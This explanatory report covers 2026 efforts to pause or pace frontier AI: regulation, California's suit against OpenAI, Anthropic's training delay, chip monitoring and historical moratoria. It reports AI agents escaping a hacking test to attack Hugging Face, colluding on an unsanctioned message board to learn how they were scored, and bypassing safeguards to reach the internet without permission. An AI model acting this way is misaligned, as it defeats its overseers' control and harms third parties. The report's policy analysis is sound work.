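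No federal agency has a general power to stop any of the three. Amodei wants mandatory testing, but President Trump's executive order on AI does not require it. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord's safety standards are voluntary and include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unauthorised access. Trump also plans a ten-person oversight board (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

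President Trump has also signed an order meant to curtail state AI laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Export controls on advanced chips are the only strong federal power over AI that already requires permission in advance. A company needs a licence to sell controlled chips to China, so the sale can't legally go ahead until an official approves it. The controls can slow training in a country that can't make or smuggle enough chips. They don't stop a developer in California, and they can't recall chips that have already arrived or a model that anyone can download.

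### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A public nuisance endangers or interferes with the community as a whole, and abatement means removing it.

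According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI allegedly leaves out or removes safeguards when training and testing models, although it had assured the public that it strictly controlled these experiments. It has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

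California's suit against OpenAI is unusual because it concerns what a company does before release. A judge could in principle issue an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, that restricts how OpenAI trains or tests its models. California also wants the company to give up profits from the practices the state considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot caused users.

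OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point is a weak defence if OpenAI's own testing was careless, but a better argument about the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to do the same experiments. A lawsuit also puts the burden of persuading a judge on California, which complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. An applicant for a reactor licence who withheld information in that way would not get the licence.

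### What companies say about stopping themselves

A company can stop its own work at any stage without a new law. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He named no outside body to decide when that point had come. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies admit slowing down weakens their position against competitors.

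OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit only when safeguards have proved effective. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that their proposal includes no government role and no means of enforcement.

Peer opinion has some force in this industry too. Amodei tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The account is plausible, since the best AI researchers are scarce, but it comes from someone whose company benefits from a reputation for safety. This pressure also works best for practices that hurt a company less than losing good candidates would, and a long pause in training might hurt it far more.

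In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company can slow down a little and keep its lead if its competitors do the same. It has much less reason to stay paused while they catch up.

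| Lever in December 2026 | Can it stop training? | Can it stop internal use? | Can it stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No explicit power | No explicit power | Yes, within the EU |
| California and New York laws | No | No | No |
| US federal government | No general power | No general power | No general power |
| Chip export controls | They can slow it abroad | Only by limiting computing power abroad | No |
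| California's lawsuit | Possibly, at one company | Possibly, at one company | Possibly, at one company |
| Companies' own policies | Yes, if the company chooses | Yes, if the company chooses | Yes, if the company chooses |

### Licensing and the power to block a model

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. It would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, or reverse one, if the risk was unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected.

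In November, two months after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, Amodei proposed stronger measures. According to Parekh's summary, the government could block training runs inside a company as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work in AI companies with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners work inside banks, and check whether safety practices work as the company describes. Under another part of the plan, an agency would stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Parekh says that this, combined with the power to block training, would come close to a licence to train.

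It would work as a licence if a developer had to wait for approval before starting a run, because a slow or undecided agency would then hold up the run. If the developer could start at once and the agency had to intervene, the agency would need to notice the danger in time and prove its case quickly. The embedded evaluators would help it do so, because they could see problems that a company did not want to report.

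The proposal also needs a rule for which models it covers. In September Amodei considered limiting the computation that companies use to improve AI capabilities, but he now prefers capability thresholds. Under thresholds, a developer could go faster by making its models safer, whereas a limit on computation would slow careful and careless developers alike. But computation is easier to measure than capabilities, because an agency would have to test models for dangerous abilities, and the tests may miss some.

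Critics suspect that strict rules would protect Anthropic from competition, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted they would when the June proposal appeared. Large companies can usually afford testing more easily than small ones. A threshold would exempt developers of smaller models, but not a new company trying to build a frontier model. This suspicion is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the standards, but it does not show that the models are safe without them.

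A government could also misuse this power by punishing a company it disliked. Amodei would limit the June version to the four named dangers and add protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise warns against overly broad regulatory power. The NRC's independence offers a partial model, since President Carter could press it to resume licensing but could not issue a licence himself.

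### Monitoring the chips

A national licence cannot bind a developer in another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would control AI development through computing hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers, so inspectors could count them.

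The proposal measures a training run by its total arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

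Governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, power consumption and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to the monitored chips to check whether owners were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

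A rough calculation shows why the proposal limits the size of clusters. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

### Can anyone verify it?

The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics. A government with 1,600 hidden chips, which would cost about $50 million at the 2025 price, could exceed the upper limit in about two weeks. Many governments could afford the chips, which would fit in an ordinary building.

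But one such violation would produce a model smaller than DeepSeek-R1. The same hidden cluster would need about forty years to train a model a thousand times larger, while a faster run would need far more chips and electricity and would be easier to find. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every small cluster, as long as they can catch the large ones.

That reply gets weaker as methods improve, because each year a developer can achieve more with the same computation. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better training methods and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and tell nobody, whereas a thousand chips need a building and a power supply.

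### Surveillance and rival states

Monitoring on this scale would give governments considerable power over research and computing. The MIRI proposal concedes that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, although its authors think the current course carries more of that risk. The limit of 16 chips would not affect personal computers or most small organisations. The restrictions on research are more troubling, since officials would have to decide which ideas people may pursue.

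Rival states make any national pause difficult. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, but neither country enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under their proposal, the two countries would offer others security and access to AI for permitted uses. They would pressure those that refused with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Disruption could itself start a conflict, particularly if the target had nuclear weapons.

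Amodei opposes a general pause partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. These policies partly conflict. Unlike export controls, a monitoring agreement needs China's consent, and Chinese leaders may be reluctant to open their data centres to a country that is trying to keep them short of chips. However, the United States could offer to ease the controls in return. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would let them share warnings but would not require either to halt AI development.

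Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest building an "Off Switch" before deciding whether to use it. It would consist of the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to halt dangerous AI work on demand. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree to prepare for an emergency.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with a US government race for dominance, light regulation and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They think it has the lowest risk of losing control of AI, and no more risk of misuse or war than the others. They admit that it would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and would still leave a moderate risk of locking in a bad political order. These ratings are their own judgements and assume that the default course probably leads to catastrophe. Someone who thinks that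 unlikely would give more weight to the lost benefits and to the danger of giving governments an off switch.

### Past levers and their nearest AI equivalents

| Past lever | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of peers, 1974 | Company promises, the White House accord and pressure from employees | Companies are competing for far larger rewards |
| Grant conditions and public funding, 1976 and 2014 | Conditions on government contracts | Frontier developers rely mainly on private investors and customers |
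| Reactor operating licence, 1979 | Proposed power to block a training run | Developers do not yet need permission to train |
| Airworthiness certificate and grounding orders | EU power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It covers only the EU market and misses unreleased models |
| Blocking vote on GM crops, 1998–2004 | None | No model has to wait for governments to approve it |
| Court ruling that halted reactor licensing, 2012 | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | The court can bind only one company, and the state has to prove its case |
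| Foreign regulators' own groundings, 2019 | Proposed chip monitoring under an international agreement | Countries can ban an aircraft from their airspace, but can't stop training abroad without cooperation or coercion |

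## Which pauses of frontier AI have been proposed or tried?

No government has paused the training of frontier AI models. The only pauses that have taken effect are short ones that Anthropic and OpenAI imposed on themselves in 2026. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and the companies' employees have asked for much more.

### Calls for a pause, 2023 to July 2026

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check.

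More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer paused in response and no government imposed a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his AI company xAI that July, before the six months were up. The same month, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether an AI system behaves as people intend) would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This objection is reasonable for alignment research but weaker against the rest of the letter, since companies and governments could have used six months to work on audits and common rules,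 which they were still arguing about in late 2026.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The agreement drafted by MIRI's researchers is a similar but much more detailed plan.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Because the prohibition could end if these conditions were met, it was a moratorium, and the conditions resemble those of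 the 2015 summit on genome editing. The statement was only a few lines long and left open who would judge whether the conditions had been met and how anyone would know that a training run was about to produce superintelligence.

The next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for slowing automated AI research across the whole industry, but did not ask for a pause.

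The employees explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Because the statement asked for tools first, people who disagreed about when to use them could sign it more easily, but it obliged nobody to stop anything.

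### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to stop training if its models reached certain capabilities and it could not be certain that they would be safe. In February it dropped that pledge in favour of more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

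The attack on Hugging Face in July did much to change the debate. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign for a halt to AI development, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's agents had started escaping in May, and that METR's findings were much worse than the company's first announcements had implied. Amodei, who opposes a halt, was also alarmed.

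After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house tests too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also temporarily paused some training. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission, Lotz reports.

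Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, although the Hugging Face attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, he worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That is one person's forecast, but the agents in the attack had already cooperated against a target nobody had asked them to attack.

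The September plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

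Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had.

According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft responded favourably within hours, as did Musk. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax. The favourable replies required nothing of the rivals, since the second step depended on an agreement that did not yet exist.

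In November METR added evidence for Amodei's first concern. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

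### What Anthropic delayed on 30 November

News reports differed on whether Anthropic had announced a delay in releasing a model or in training one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens by describing a pause in the release of the company's latest model. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes a delay in training, despite its headline. ABC News mentions only training.

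*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph from Amodei's essay in which he says that pre-training of Anthropic's next model was due in November and will now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model, so the delay applies to a model that does not exist yet. In another passage, quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei says that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause has no end date and lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

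Both kinds of report were therefore partly right, but the six weeks belong to training.

Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic wanted to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve the next model's alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It will make that judgement itself, and Amodei did not say how much progress would be enough.

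The company said it was using the time to move technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These changes probably matter more than the six weeks, because the staff will stay in their new jobs after training resumes.

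### The 14-day wait and the proposed 60 to 90 days

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety and security work, and researchers can keep improving capabilities with older models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

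Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested 60 to 90 days as a starting point for a federal law that would make the same wait compulsory. He would let a qualified agency increase it substantially. Companies could go on training and selling models during the wait, so the law would not pause AI development. Anthropic has not adopted the proposed length, and its own wait is much shorter, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out.

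Earlier in November, annawang (2026) had suggested a stricter version in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A company could use a new model internally only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The count would begin when the company sent an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint that identifies the exact version of the model, so that the company could not secretly swap in a different one. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency. This plan also would not restrict training, because doing so would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

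Waiting periods were one of five principles that Amodei wanted in federal law. The others were risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, compulsory outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a requirement that safeguards keep pace with capabilities. The last comes closest to a pause, because the government could block a model that failed to meet it, even during training. Amodei suggested that CAISI could decide when to use that power. He still rejects a general pause, but this law could require an individual developer to stop until its safeguards caught up.

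| Proposal or step | What would stop | Who would stop it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if they refused | After at least six months |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training the most powerful general systems | Governments, by treaty | When developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
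| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | On scientific consensus and public support |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Governments and companies, once they have the tools | Not stated |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Nothing entirely, but progress would slow | Companies, with government support | Not stated |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pre-training of one model | Anthropic | In January, if Anthropic is satisfied |
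| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | After 14 days |
| Proposed legal waiting period | The same, at all frontier companies | Congress, by law | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Proposed blocking power | Training, use or release of an unsafe model | A federal agency | When safeguards match the model's capabilities |

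### How much time would these steps buy?

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Several critics have calculated that the measures he proposed would gain far less time.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new AI model starts another wait. It is still small because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

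In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler estimate. If Anthropic is six more generations of models away from losing control, and nothing happens during each 14-day wait, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström calls those assumptions optimistic. They seem to be, since the more complex model, which allows research to continue during the waits, gives only 37 days.

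The six-week training delay gains even less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has postponed one training run but has not stopped its research, so its methods will keep improving until January. Lifland's group was more positive about the waiting periods. It estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

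All the forecasts except Häggström's come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not independently confirm one another, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The numbers are less secure than the general point that a pause on one activity gains little time if most of the work can continue despite it.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is worth trying as practice, because a company that has never delayed its own use of a new model does not know what would go wrong if it had to do so for three months.

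### Does Anthropic gain from slowing down?

Some critics worry instead that the proposals would suit Anthropic too well. Karpf accepts that the company's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market while its chief executive was proposing rules for the industry. On 19 November Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. When it announced the training delay eleven days later, its shares rose almost 16% in a day.

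The charge of regulatory capture has some force, because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a law requiring them would impose new costs mainly on its competitors. The share price is poor evidence either way, because investors may have welcomed the delay, expected it to be harmless or reacted to something else.

The details of Amodei's proposal count against the charge. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on both, though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

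### Surveillance and China

People who fear a surveillance state object mainly to a worldwide moratorium, which would need the kind of chip monitoring that MIRI's researchers propose. Anthropic's voluntary steps don't raise this problem, and embedded evaluators would watch a few companies rather than the public. But these milder measures avoid the problem partly because they don't cover other countries. Commenting on the employees' statement, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

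China is Amodei's main reason for rejecting a full pause. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of the lead, and a one-year pause by the United States alone would use up all of it.

He does not think this rules out caution. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and it has other ways to hold China back, including three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei supports.

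Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that the risk cannot become very small without an international agreement. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the lead could last. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

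Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and neither Amodei nor Lifland can yet prove his estimate. If a year or two of careful work would be enough, the United States might manage it with export controls and a modest slowdown. But if alignment takes a decade, the United States can't slow down long enough to solve it without losing its lead.

### Should a company stop on its own?

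Häggström and others want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop developing frontier AI without waiting for a law or for each other. Supporters call this "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help much and the driver needs to stop.

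The usual objection to a leading company stopping on its own is that another company would take the lead. Amodei adds that Anthropic's example influences other companies more when Anthropic is in front. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic being in front also makes them race harder, and that Amodei admits Anthropic would still have some influence from second place. The disagreement is partly about what rivals would do. If they continued at full speed, a company that stopped would delay the danger only by the length of its lead, perhaps a few months. A stop by the leading developer could also shock governments into acting, but nobody has tried it.

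Protesters had made a similar demand on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety.

Some researchers think there is little time left for a law. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in November that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved a lot. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that in many scenarios only aggressive pacing or a pause within the same period would avert a catastrophe. He advises campaigners to target the companies and California's government, and thinks Congress or President Trump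 would become a promising target only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) opposes any pause, arguing that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be very hard to restart. On this view, a pause would probably become an "AI winter" and superintelligence might never arrive, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of human extinction. Anthropic's rising share price shows that investors can tolerate a six-week delay to one training run, but it is weak evidence of how they would react if every company stopped with no date for resuming. People who think extinction is likely, or who care more about those already alive than about what superintelligence might achieve, would accept the loss of investment to gain more time.

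## How well do the historical cases fit frontier AI?

People who want to pause frontier AI often point out that earlier pauses worked. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past pauses held.
2. They held for reasons that also apply to AI.
3. So a pause on AI could hold.

The historical cases are used to argue only that a moratorium on frontier AI is possible, not that one is likely or wise. Even if that argument fails, a moratorium could still be possible, because AI has features that the older technologies lacked. For example, frontier training depends on specialised chips that inspectors can count, and nothing similar existed for recombinant DNA.

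### Did past pauses hold?

Asilomar is the favourite example. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents it as a model for AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses it to argue that careful controls need not sacrifice progress. In its account, biologists paused, agreed on containment levels, and then did decades of research without a documented public health incident. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, repeats the claim that research centres "universally observed" the pause.

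The evidence that scientists complied with the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research is weaker than the number of citations suggests, because Abiri and Vermeer both cite the same 2008 article by Paul Berg, who led the committee that asked for the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974, so we can say only that no violation is known. The Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992, and outsiders could not tell what its scientists were doing. The research does have a good safety record, but later studies found the standard laboratory bacterium much less dangerous than people had feared, so the record might have been just as good without a pause.

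In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser also dispute the legend that the scientists governed themselves. After Asilomar, citizens in Cambridge, Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other cities debated local rules. Cambridge went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring regular site inspections, and it still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the public debate with building trust in the research.

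They also describe a failed attempt to pause publication. In spring 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a nuclear weapon, asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission. Some refused. Szilard then proposed that journals register papers but hold them back until publication was safe, which was also hard to organise without enforcement. When fission papers did become scarcer in the *Physical Review*, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists thought this confirmed their suspicions and pressed their government harder to take the matter seriously. Szilard was trying to stop publication, not research, but the episode shows how a rival can read restraint as a sign of secret work.

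So some past pauses held and others did not. That is enough for the argument if AI resembles the ones that held.

### Do the same reasons apply to AI?

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Reactor licensing, 1979 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | Biologists in many laboratories | Utilities that needed a licence | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Money at stake | Mainly research grants | About $2 million a week for each delayed reactor | Tens of billions of dollars |
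| Rivalry between states | Little open rivalry | Little | Intense |
| Can outsiders see the work? | Hardly | Easily | Large training runs, yes; new algorithms, no |
| How soon could others take over? | Almost at once | Not for years | Within months |

Frontier AI has fewer actors than recombinant DNA research had, and their work is easier to detect. A biologist needed only benchtop equipment in an ordinary building, while a frontier developer needs a data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a halt based on the chip monitoring that MIRI's researchers proposed. People could keep using existing models, but only as long as those models were not catastrophically dangerous. If someone built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor its use, even on small clusters.

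Encryption shows how hard it is to control software. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, but it could not stop the software and the knowledge from spreading, as Vermeer recounts. The weaker versions that companies made for export contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer therefore warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

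Rivalry is a more serious difference. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus, but American and Chinese AI developers are competing over a technology that both governments regard as strategic. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that a lead this fragile is not worth giving up safety for. That is a good argument against racing, but the same figures suggest that a country pausing alone would soon fall behind.

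*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead rival states to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is plausible if each government expects to lose from a system that nobody controls. The paper's signs of growing support include a 2023 poll in which about 60% of respondents backed a six-month pause, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, but neither required a government to give anything up.

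An AI pause would also become harder to maintain over time in a way the older moratoria did not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Computing power would keep growing during those five years, so a secret project could reach the level of the pause in less and less time. Suppose such a project would need 32 months at the start of the pause, and its computing power doubles every year. By the end, it would need one month, and the other country would have that long to notice and respond. A five-year pause might therefore have to limit the production of chips as well as their use.

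The reasons for compliance therefore apply only partly to frontier AI. Scientists kept to the 1974 pause because of peer opinion, which is unlikely to restrain companies with this much at stake. Operators complied with the reactor and aircraft pauses because they could not operate without permission or hide a violation for long. Governments could create similar conditions for large training runs, so the precedents support a compulsory pause better than a voluntary one.

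### Does a pause need agreement about the risk?

Vermeer concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks. He says the genetic engineers of the 1970s broadly agreed that the risks were meaningful, even when they disagreed about how to address them. The record suggests they agreed more about the response than about the risks. Members of Berg's committee privately thought there was probably little or no risk. Participants at Asilomar disagreed about the size of the danger, but nearly all of them accepted containment.

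AI researchers may be no more divided than the biologists were. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But AI researchers have no agreed precaution that would let work continue, as containment did for the biologists.

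Vermeer acknowledged that an incident might change the outlook. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports this, since companies delayed some training afterwards, but it did not lead to a general pause.

Vermeer also classes genetic engineering as not "dual-use", meaning that it did not have both civilian and military applications. A footnote limits this to biotechnology policy at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons aside. Even so, the label describes the conference's agenda better than the technology, because the organisers had excluded military uses from the discussion. An AI agreement that similarly covered only accidents would leave out much of what worries governments.

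### What does nuclear history show?

Nuclear technology is the other popular comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons from it. These studies commonly acknowledge large differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes faster, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

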